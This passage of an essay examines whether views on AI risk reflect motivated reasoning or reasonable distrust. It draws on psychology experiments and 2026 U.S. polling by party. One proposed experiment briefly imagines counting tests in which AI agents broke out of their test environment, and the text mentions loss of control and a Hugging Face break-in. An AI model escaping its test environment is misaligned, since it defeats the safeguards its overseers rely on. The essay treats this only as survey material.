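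Executives can also reassure people, so Clara could treat both warnings and reassurances as signs of safety without breaking the rule, as long as she took silence as a strong enough sign of danger to balance them. Likewise, someone who believes AI is dangerous, and who hears a company's warning as a confession and its reassurance as a cover-up, has to take its silence as a sign of safety.

### Testing a critic and a believer

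Bayes' rule takes the listener's probabilities as given, so it doesn't correct for bias in them. A person who dislikes Amodei can hear his warning first and decide afterward that he would have said it anyway. Looking at how the same listener treats other statements can reveal this bias.

One test is whether a listener distrusts a speaker just as much when he says something the listener wants to hear. Suppose someone calls Altman a salesman when he warns of extinction, but quotes his predictions about automation as proof of what employers are planning. That person is using two different estimates of Altman's honesty. However, it is reasonable to trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. If an executive admitted that his chatbot didn't work, a skeptic could believe him and still doubt his boasts. A fair test therefore compares statements that would benefit the speaker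 about equally.

The other test is whether the listener would also have dismissed the opposite statement or act. In 2023, for example, the critic Brian Merchant doubted OpenAI's fears because it let Microsoft put its model in a search engine, and also because it stopped publishing its code, so he seems to have counted both openness and secrecy against the company.

But those two acts are consistent. A company that sells access to its product while hiding the code is protecting its business, and a frightened company would have withheld both the product and the code. Merchant's view therefore left OpenAI a way to earn his trust. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public in April 2026 and put off training its next model in November. By his 2023 standard, each decision should make him think at least slightly better of Anthropic's sincerity. If he called both marketing, it would be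 hard to say what a company could do to show him it was sincere.

Merchant does well on the first test. The harm he believes in most is to workers, and AI executives predict it too. He could easily have quoted the executives when they agreed with him, but he interviewed hundreds of workers instead.

Rutger Bregman, who accuses the left of denying AI's power, is less even-handed. He criticized the MIT study of corporate AI projects in detail, disputing its figures, when it went against his view. Jack Clark's 60% forecast suited him, and he addressed Clark's commercial interest only in passing, by pointing to academics. Both replies are sound, but he put much more effort into challenging the number he wanted to reject.

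If Clark had said 5%, he would have had the same expertise, and his company would have had an obvious reason to calm regulators. If Bregman would have dismissed that lower figure as spin, he should discount the higher one as well. He could drop Clark's estimate and still rely on the academics.

Readers can apply these tests only loosely to published essays, because they rarely know what the writer would have said if the facts had been different. Experimenters can apply them more strictly by randomly assigning each person to see one of two opposite statements.

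### When people decide who is an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman invented scientists with excellent credentials. They told some participants that a scientist considered a risk high and others that he considered it low. The risks were climate change, the burial of nuclear waste, and laws letting people carry concealed handguns. Participants then judged whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

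The participants' answers depended on whether the scientist agreed with them. People who favored hierarchy and individual freedom were more inclined to consider him an expert when he called the climate risk low, while people with egalitarian and communal values were more inclined to do so when he called it high. His credentials were the same in both cases. As a group, the participants failed the second test, because reversing his conclusion changed whether they thought he was an expert.

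When people who doubt a danger lose more trust in someone who warns of it than believers do, it can look like bias, but it can also happen without bias. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be honest or a salesman. An honest speaker warns 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, while a salesman warns 80% of the time either way. A listener who is 20% sure of the danger expects an honest speaker to warn 32% of the time, so a warning lowers her trust that the speaker is honest from 50% to 29% (32/112). A listener who is 80% sure expects an honest speaker to warn 68% of the time, so her trust falls only to 46%. Both apply the same rule to the same warning, but the doubter loses far more trust. Similarly, someone confident that a stove is cold will think less of a person who shouts that it is hot.

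James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) raised this problem in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. People who sincerely want the right answer but disagree about which sources are credible will respond to climate evidence much as motivated reasoners would. Researchers therefore cannot tell the two groups apart if their experiment records only how people respond.

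*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) identifies a flaw in two popular experimental designs. In one, experimenters describe identical methods as reaching either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly party. Experimenters intend these changes to affect only what participants want to believe. But a different conclusion may also fit better or worse with what participants already thought, and a different party label also tells them something about the source. Kahan's invented scientists are an example of the first design. Experiments on reactive devaluation, which change the supposed author of a peace plan, have much the same weakness as the second.

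### Arithmetic with a political answer

One way to reduce the problem is to ask a question whose right answer doesn't depend on who is speaking. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a made-up study and asked what it showed. For some the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime.

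*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures that are easy to misread. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and colleagues could make the same numbers support the opposite answer by swapping the column headings.

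Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, people who were better with numbers did better, and political outlook made no meaningful difference. On the gun ban problem, participants were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among people with low numerical skill and 45 points among people with high numerical skill. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people used their skill selectively, checking the easy, wrong answer and finding the mistake when that answer was unwelcome, but accepting it when it was welcome.

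This result became famous because it implied that better reasoning makes political bias worse. It was less certain than its fame suggested, since the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points. Persson, Andersson and colleagues publicly registered their plan before repeating the study in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with the replication, reports that the replication did not reproduce the finding about numeracy. Other researchers list the replication among the mixed results.

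Those other researchers, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, ran a larger test of their own in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Kahan had argued that some replications failed because their samples did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro's team therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, after confirming with one of the original authors that it was good enough. They tested attitudes on health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation as well as gun control.

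Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But this gap was no larger among more numerate participants, who did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was smaller in the more numerate half, at 2 points, which could be chance, compared with 19 points in the less numerate half.

The idea that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves has therefore lost much of its support. Critics on both sides should stop using it to explain why professors dismiss AI risk or engineers believe in it. But being good with numbers didn't remove this bias in the larger study, so it's still fair to say that intelligence doesn't reliably protect against bias.

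The 9.3-point gap could still arise without political bias. A participant who cannot do the sum has to guess, and it is sensible to guess in line with what one already believes about guns. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by asking people about their prior beliefs and adjusting for them. Prior beliefs had an effect of about 6 points, but the effect of political identity fell only to about 8. This is some of the best evidence that people misread facts for political reasons and not just because of what they already believe. But because the adjustment is statistical, any part of people's beliefs that the survey measured badly could show up as political bias. An effect of 8 points also means that politics made no difference to most people's answers.

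Party affiliation may be the wrong thing to measure. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, treats political outlook as only a stand-in for the groups people care about, since few ordinary people define themselves by ideology. For AI, the group whose approval matters to someone might be an English department, an illustrators' union or the staff of a start-up. A survey that recorded only whether participants were Democrats or Republicans would miss most of the pressure to agree with such groups.

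### What the AI studies measured

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, applied the table experiment to AI in two studies in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants. People first answered questions about their feelings toward AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. Then they read a table comparing a human method with an AI one.

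The table in the first study showed how many citizens were satisfied or dissatisfied with how their town had handled their parking permit application. In one version, human clerks had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants, while the AI system had 202 and 41. The AI had a higher satisfaction rate, 83% to 78%, though the clerks had more satisfied applicants in total. Another version swapped the numbers so that the clerks did better. A control group saw the same figures labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B," which gave them no reason to prefer either answer. The second study used tables about safety failures in self-driving cars and about predictions of whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after release.

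In the parking study, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose the right answer when it strongly fitted their feelings about AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly clashed with them. Enthusiasts showed this bias as well as skeptics, tending to miss the right answer when humans had done better than AI. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For predictions about prisoners, unwelcome figures made people do worse, but welcome ones did not make them do better. In the control groups, feelings about AI had no effect.

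Wanting stricter regulation had much less influence. It clearly mattered only for the predictions about prisoners, where an unwelcome result lowered the chance of a correct answer by up to 15 percentage points. Solution aversion would predict a stronger effect, since people who dislike regulation have a motive to think well of AI. However, Hemesath and Tepe measured views on regulation with a single question, because answers to the items in their longer questionnaire were inconsistent with one another.

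Two features of the study make the 20 points harder to interpret. Only 52% of the answers in the parking study were correct, close to the 50% expected from chance, so many people were probably guessing. The study also did not adjust for prior beliefs about which method worked better. It asked people which one they thought performed better "based on this information," but someone who had dealt with town clerks for years might reasonably let that experience influence the answer.

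The study was also about how well AI performs, not about the danger of losing control of it. Someone who dislikes AI and underestimates how well it handles permits fits Kagan-Kans's complaint that hostility makes people underestimate the technology. But the table about cars covered life-threatening failures, and people who disliked AI tended to overestimate the danger shown in those figures. Dislike of AI can therefore make people underestimate its ability and overestimate the danger of accidents. Existential risk depends on AI being both very capable and unsafe, so dislike could raise or lower a person's estimate of that risk.

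Disliking AI is also different from disliking the people who sell it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss a distinction between surface attitudes, such as an opinion about immigration, and the broader identities and worldviews beneath them. The German study measured a surface attitude. Critics who say that the left cannot bear to agree with Altman are making a claim about identity, and the bias in the German study did not vary much with political ideology. Hutmacher and colleagues think identity may be what lets an attitude distort judgment, but they consider it an open question whether all motivated reasoning works that way. In their example, a coffee drinker who doubts a report that coffee is unhealthy may be protecting a daily pleasure or his picture of himself as a coffee drinker.

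O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) studied the broader worldviews in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*. In April and May 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers who had just finished a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. They asked about AI in policing, medical diagnosis, vehicles, weapons, job automation, and personalized services. They also measured four general values: individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion, and skepticism about technology.

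All four values were important in explaining people's attitudes toward AI. People who expected AI to bring benefits were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not affect their views on how to govern it. The technology workers were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it. So people's opinions about AI rules seem to depend more on their general outlook than on what they hope to gain from the technology.

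These results fit both motivated reasoning and reasonable distrust. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues define people who are skeptical about technology as cynical about the intentions of those who develop it. Ben would probably score high on that scale, and his cynicism is why he gives a warning no weight. The survey can show that such people think differently about AI, but not whether they are cynical because cynicism is warranted or because their friends share it.

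The statistical model also assumes that values shape opinions about AI and not the other way round. The researchers justified this by arguing that AI was too small a part of public life to change anyone's values. That was reasonable in 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. It would be harder to defend now, when some people say that their disappointment with technology moved them to the left.

### An experiment on AI risk

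To separate bias from distrust, an experimenter would need to know how much each participant should have changed their mind. Participants could begin by stating how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years. They would then estimate how likely each of several speakers would be to give a warning if the danger were severe, and if it were not, and say how much they like each speaker. After answering these questions, they would see a randomly chosen statement in which a speaker they liked or disliked either warned or reassured them.

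Each participant's own answers determine, by Bayes' rule, how much their belief should change. Staying at 20% is correct for someone who gives Ben's probabilities but 30 points too low for someone who gives Anna's. Many people would fall short because they find probabilities confusing or change their minds slowly, but that should happen equally with speakers they like. If people fell short mainly when a disliked speaker said something unwelcome, and moved as far as they should when the same speaker said something welcome, distrust could not explain the difference.

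Dislike of a speaker may already have shaped the probabilities a participant gives. A person may say that Altman would warn the public whether or not the danger was real because it is pleasant to think so. The experimenter needs to change the motive without changing the information, and the designs that Tappin and colleagues criticize fail to do this. Half the participants could be told that members of a group they belong to will see their named answers, while the other half answer in private. Since both halves would hear the same speaker say the same thing, any difference between them would come from the pressure not to concede in front of the group. Some people would only be hiding their real opinion in public, so the experimenter should question everyone again in private a few weeks later.

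Paying people for accurate answers would be another way to change the motive. Nobody can pay out on a forecast of extinction, but researchers could pay for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as the length of the coding tasks METR finds AI can complete. If payment brought the forecasts of skeptics and believers closer together, at least some of their disagreement had little to do with the evidence.

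Hemesath and Tepe suggest the simpler improvement of varying who produced the table. They take the idea from a model by the political scientist Andrew Little, in which people sometimes reject evidence entirely because it would lead them to an unpleasant belief. For AI risk, the table could give the number of tests in which AI agents broke out of their test environment under two sets of safeguards. Some participants would read that Anthropic had run the tests, and others that a university had. The experimenter would have to ask participants which safeguards did better in the table, and then separately whether they believed it. A person who distrusts Anthropic can reasonably answer no to the second question, but has no good reason to get the first one wrong.

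Any of these experiments would need many participants. Kahan and colleagues had 1,111, and the margin of error on their most important comparison was 16 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many people, and 8 points would still be too wide to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Stagnaro and colleagues found.

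## Whether concern about AI follows party lines

In 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In the first survey, 31% of Democrats said they were more concerned, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2023, the figures were 46% for Democrats and 59% for Republicans. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by June 2025 they were 51% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans.

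The share of U.S. adults more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, because Democrats' worry grew while Republicans' worry shrank. When Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, the share was 52%, the same as in 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that figure down by age rather than party. The claim that Democrats are now the more worried party is therefore based on other questions.

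Pew's question covers any concern about AI, from annoying chatbots to job loss. The change has been greater for existential risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found a similar but weaker pattern in December 2025. The share of voters extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, and by 13 points among liberals.

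These figures are evidence against the claim that the left as a whole laughs at AI risk. Kagan-Kans made that claim about writers and academics, and he may still be right about them. But if ordinary liberals took their view of AI from The Nation or n+1, fewer of them would probably have come to fear extinction.

### Large gaps and small ones in the same month

Answers to two poll questions from 2026 make AI look like a partisan issue. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled adults and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). A few days earlier, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns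 are rising quickly* (2026).

Other polls from the same month make concern about AI look much less partisan. Politico's survey asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and the breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) implies that about 72% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 61% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page report on an online poll of likely voters that names no pollster, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritize safety over innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from 2,051 interviews that views do not closely follow partisanship. Whether people expected AI to take jobs better predicted their other opinions about it.

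Two larger surveys ask about several aspects of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a panel of adults in early 2026 and again that summer, and published both rounds in *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers confidence in government and in companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of well-known companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point.

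| Question | Source | Date | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | 7 |
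| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Blaze | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) | 11 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 74% | 61% | 13 |
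| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Pointer | September 24–28, 2026 | U.S. adults | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | U.S. adults | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| OpenAI's reputation score | Axios | 2026 | Americans | – | – | 12, higher among Republicans |
| Anthropic's reputation score | Axios | 2026 | Americans | – | – | 1 |

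Part of the variation in the party gap is noise. Annenberg interviewed 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the summer, so a gap of less than about seven points could be due to chance. But chance cannot explain the gaps of more than 20 points on some questions.

The wording explains some of it, because saying that AI is developing "too fast" comes close to saying that someone should slow it down, which had become a political position by late September. Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Trump had rejected one, arguing that China would gain. A Republican can worry about AI without siding with Amodei. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who told the Associated Press that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI, including that it makes people lazy, but that its speed didn't really bother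 her.

Politico's poll shows the same gap between seeing a danger and supporting a remedy. Among Trump voters, 61% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 44% wanted to pause AI development, while 40% wanted it to continue. At least one in six Trump voters therefore saw at least a moderate risk of extinction but did not favor a pause. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause.

The gap between the parties over AI's pace may also have grown during 2026. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. At the start of June, with a slightly different question, YouGov found 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points. In July it found 68% and 56%, a gap of 12 points. AP-NORC's September poll found a gap of 22 points. The June and July polls are the most comparable, and between them the share who thought AI was moving too fast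 fell by 10 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. If that fall is real, it began before Trump's "HOAX" remark of September 14.

### How much the parties agree

A partisan gap of 10 or 20 points is small by American standards. *Trump and AI* offers the best comparison because it asked the same voters about Trump and about AI. 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's performance as president, a gap of 73 points. The same Republicans and Democrats were 7 points apart on whether safety or innovation should come first in AI.

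Majorities of both parties also give the worried answer to most of the questions. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, that the government has done too little to regulate it, and that AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, a far larger share of the country than either party makes up. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

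Neither party is widely trusted more than the other on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Voters who do not see AI as their party's issue have less reason to defend a party line on it.

Some of this agreement comes easily, however. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but hardly anyone campaigns for the opposite. Voters also give up nothing by choosing safety over innovation in a poll. Agreement means more when the question involves an obvious trade-off. Data centers bring construction work and tax revenue, yet between Annenberg's two rounds, opposition to building them locally rose from 57% to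 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

Overall, most Americans in both parties were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, but Democrats were more worried and wanted more done about it. The parties were closer three years earlier, at least on extinction. Axios reported that in the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to see AI as a possible threat to the human race.

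### Following the president or distrusting him

Voters might be copying their leaders. Trump favors rapid development, so Republicans who trust him on this would worry less, and Democrats who dislike him might worry more. Axios suggests that his support for AI may be reassuring some Republicans. The reputation scores fit this idea. Republicans' opinion of OpenAI improved relative to Democrats', but their opinion of Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, did not. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that voters judged each company's actions by their own values.

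Many Republicans do not seem to know what Trump thinks about AI. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of them were unsure whether they approved of his AI policy, though none were unsure about his presidency. When asked about his priorities, 42% said he puts innovation first, 28% said safety, and 30% did not know. He has also sent mixed signals. He opposes a slowdown, but his White House reached a voluntary accord with the major AI companies that calls for internal and external reviews.

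Most Republicans who understood that Trump put innovation first did not share that priority. Only 18% of Republicans put innovation first themselves, while 42% thought Trump did. Even if all of the 18% were among the 42%, more than half of the 42% would still disagree with him or be undecided. Republicans' turn against local data centers also suggests that many do not share his priority, because it happened within a few months while Trump was president and his plans for AI favored the industry.

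A second possibility is that voters react to which party holds power. People generally trust the government more when their own party runs it, and Pew's figures on regulation follow that pattern. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Democrats did not lose faith in regulators in general. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States.

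Distrust of the government could reasonably make AI itself look more dangerous, without any motivated reasoning. A drug is similarly more worrying to someone who thinks its inspector is careless. A Democrat who believes that Trump will let AI companies do as they like has reason to expect more harm, whether from lost jobs or from loss of control over AI, even without having learned anything new about the technology.

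Neither Trump's opinions nor his return to office can explain the first part of the trend, though. Democrats' concern rose 20 points in Pew's surveys between 2021 and 2025, and 15 of those points came by August 2023, when Biden was president. Republicans' concern was also rising then. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, giving people in both parties something to react to.

Age explains a little of the later change. McClain and Park report that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults lean Democratic and worry about entry-level jobs. But they are only about a fifth of the adult population and many are Republicans, so their rising concern could have moved the Democratic total by at most a few points.

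The remaining explanation is that Democrats and Republicans think of different harms when they hear "AI". Democrats might think of layoffs and power plants, while Republicans might think of Chinese hackers and harm to children. Annenberg tested something close to this by asking about AI's likely impact over the next ten years in 13 areas, six in a summer survey and seven in a spring one.

| Area | Democrats expecting a negative impact | Republicans expecting a negative impact | Gap in points |
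|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Personal privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| U.S. competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Mental health | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 |

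The three areas left out of the table (education, the arts and government services) had gaps of 9 to 13 points. Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans in all 13 areas, including competition with China. Both Democrats and Republicans were most pessimistic about privacy, jobs and children's safety, so they seem to have much the same harms in mind.

The size of the gap depends on the harm, however, and is widest for the environment, which divided the parties long before ChatGPT. In another Associated Press poll, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from half a year earlier, compared with about four in ten Republicans. A poll that asks about "AI" in general will show a wider gap when data centers are in the news than when the news is about chatbots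 and children. Annenberg's list also had no item on censorship or political bias in chatbots, which might have worried Republicans more than Democrats.

Which party holds power best explains Pew's figures on regulation, and existing party disputes explain why the environmental gap is so wide. The third explanation, that Republicans are copying Trump's view of AI, has the weakest evidence. A new president would provide a better test. If a Democrat takes office and Democrats' fear of AI falls while Republicans' rises, the 2026 polls measured confidence in the government more than fear of the technology.

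### What party cues do in experiments

Polls cannot show whether voters adopt a leader's opinions or choose leaders they already agree with, but experiments can. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used subjects, such as the minimum wage, on which Trump had made both liberal-sounding and conservative-sounding statements. They could therefore truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives were the most likely to follow him.

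This result suggests that Trump could still change many Republicans' views on AI if he spoke about it clearly and often. Few voters know much about the subject, and Barber and Pope found that people with little knowledge were especially ready to follow him. So many Republicans may put safety first only because they have not yet heard a clear position from him.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether hearing their party leader's position makes people less receptive to evidence against it. They showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, with or without a statement that the leader of their own party, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded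 people about as much when their leader disagreed as when his position wasn't mentioned. Participants seemed to treat the leader's view as one more piece of information to consider alongside the arguments.

For AI, that would mean that a Republican who hears Trump call the danger a hoax becomes somewhat less worried, but that news of the break-in at Hugging Face still adds as much to his worry as it would have otherwise. Evidence could then still persuade him, which would count against the theory that loyalty makes people ignore the facts. However, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand asked about policies, and nobody can say with confidence that beliefs about a danger work the same way.

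No published experiment appears to have compared responses to a claim about AI risk with and without a real party leader's name attached. The closest is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by ARI, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. ARI told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks before its release, and 77% supported it. ARI did not ask a comparison group about the plan without mentioning Trump. Many would probably have supported testing without his name, since 83% of the same voters were worried about terrorists or hostile governments exploiting AI.

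*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run in October and early November 2024. Some participants read one of three statements from a fictitious politician with no stated party. One statement said AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, another said they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and the third was balanced. A control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org.

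In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised that demand by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. More surprisingly, people mostly moved away from their prior beliefs. The optimistic statement affected pessimists, and the pessimistic statement made optimists in particular more likely to mention job losses. Those who read the optimistic or balanced statement became about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, and those who still wanted to sign were more likely to choose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduced polarization, and they found no significant difference between countries or between left and right.

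People protecting their existing beliefs should have resisted the unwelcome statement, so the experiment counts against a strong form of motivated reasoning about AI and jobs. But the politician was anonymous, so Americans who read the statement had no side to take. The same words from Trump or Sanders might have divided them. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they read it much more closely than most voters follow a speech. The effect on policy preferences had disappeared when 2,991 of the participants were surveyed again a couple of months later.

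The survey also predates much of the political debate about AI. Battiston and colleagues suggested that parties said little about AI because politicians look for divisive subjects and AI was not one. Within two years, data centers were an issue in major midterm races and the president was arguing about extinction. The survey's statements dealt only with the economy, so the effect of political messages about loss of human control is still unknown.

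### The precedent of climate change

Kagan-Kans and Bregman compare the left's attitude to AI with the right's attitude to climate change. The comparison is also useful for understanding the party gap, because climate change was once much less partisan in the United States. A familiar explanation for the shift is that Republican politicians and industry-funded skeptics taught Republican voters to doubt the science.

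In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula use news coverage to explain the partisan division over climate change. They argue that Republican voters were reacting against Democrats at least as much as they were following their own leaders. On their account, Democratic politicians were prominent in stories about climate change, so Republicans kept hearing about the problem from people they opposed and became more skeptical, even when those Democrats sincerely wanted to raise the alarm.

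If AI follows the same course, the greatest risk to bipartisan concern is that Democrats will adopt the issue enthusiastically. A Republican who hears about superintelligence mainly from Bernie Sanders may come to see it as a left-wing fear. So far there is little sign of a backlash on existential risk. The share of conservatives worried about the end of humanity hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while the share of worried liberals rose by 19 points. Republicans' falling concern about the pace of AI could be an early backlash, but a shift in the president's favor would look the same in the polls.

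The people warning about AI also differ from those who warned about climate change. Republicans who doubted climate science could side with oil companies against Democrats and environmentalists. On AI, the heads of the companies are themselves asking for a slower pace, and Bannon and Marsha Blackburn are among the politicians who agree that there is a danger. A Republican voter who wants to dismiss the danger has to disregard people on the right and in business as well as Democrats. That obstacle would disappear if conservative critics of AI stopped speaking out or lost their standing with Republican voters.

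### How a bill about AI becomes partisan

State legislatures show how the division can start, because they were passing laws on AI before most voters had an opinion about it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how three states passed rules on AI between 2019 and 2022. Of the 7,355 legislators they emailed, 129 took part and only about 40 of those were Democrats, so the survey can detect only large differences between the parties.

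Legislators from both parties gave similar answers to general questions. Overall, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties divided on more specific questions. More Democrats than Republicans supported formal government regulation (67% vs. 38%) and thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits (51% vs. 18%). They were similarly divided over autonomous weapons.

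Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who lobbies for it, and which existing area of policy it becomes attached to. An example of the first is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that no such bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

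The same case shows that businesses sometimes lobby for regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members lose money when courts release defendants without bail, which the software could encourage. Because this older industry felt threatened by AI, Republicans who listen to business had a reason to regulate it. Jacobson and colleagues expect this kind of alliance to weaken as AI developers learn to lobby state by state.

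In Illinois, whether the parties agreed depended on the remedy. In 2019, legislators from both parties supported a rule requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. In Colorado, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021, but several Republicans supported limits on facial recognition the following year, after a debate that included testimony from six academics and concerned schools as much as the police.

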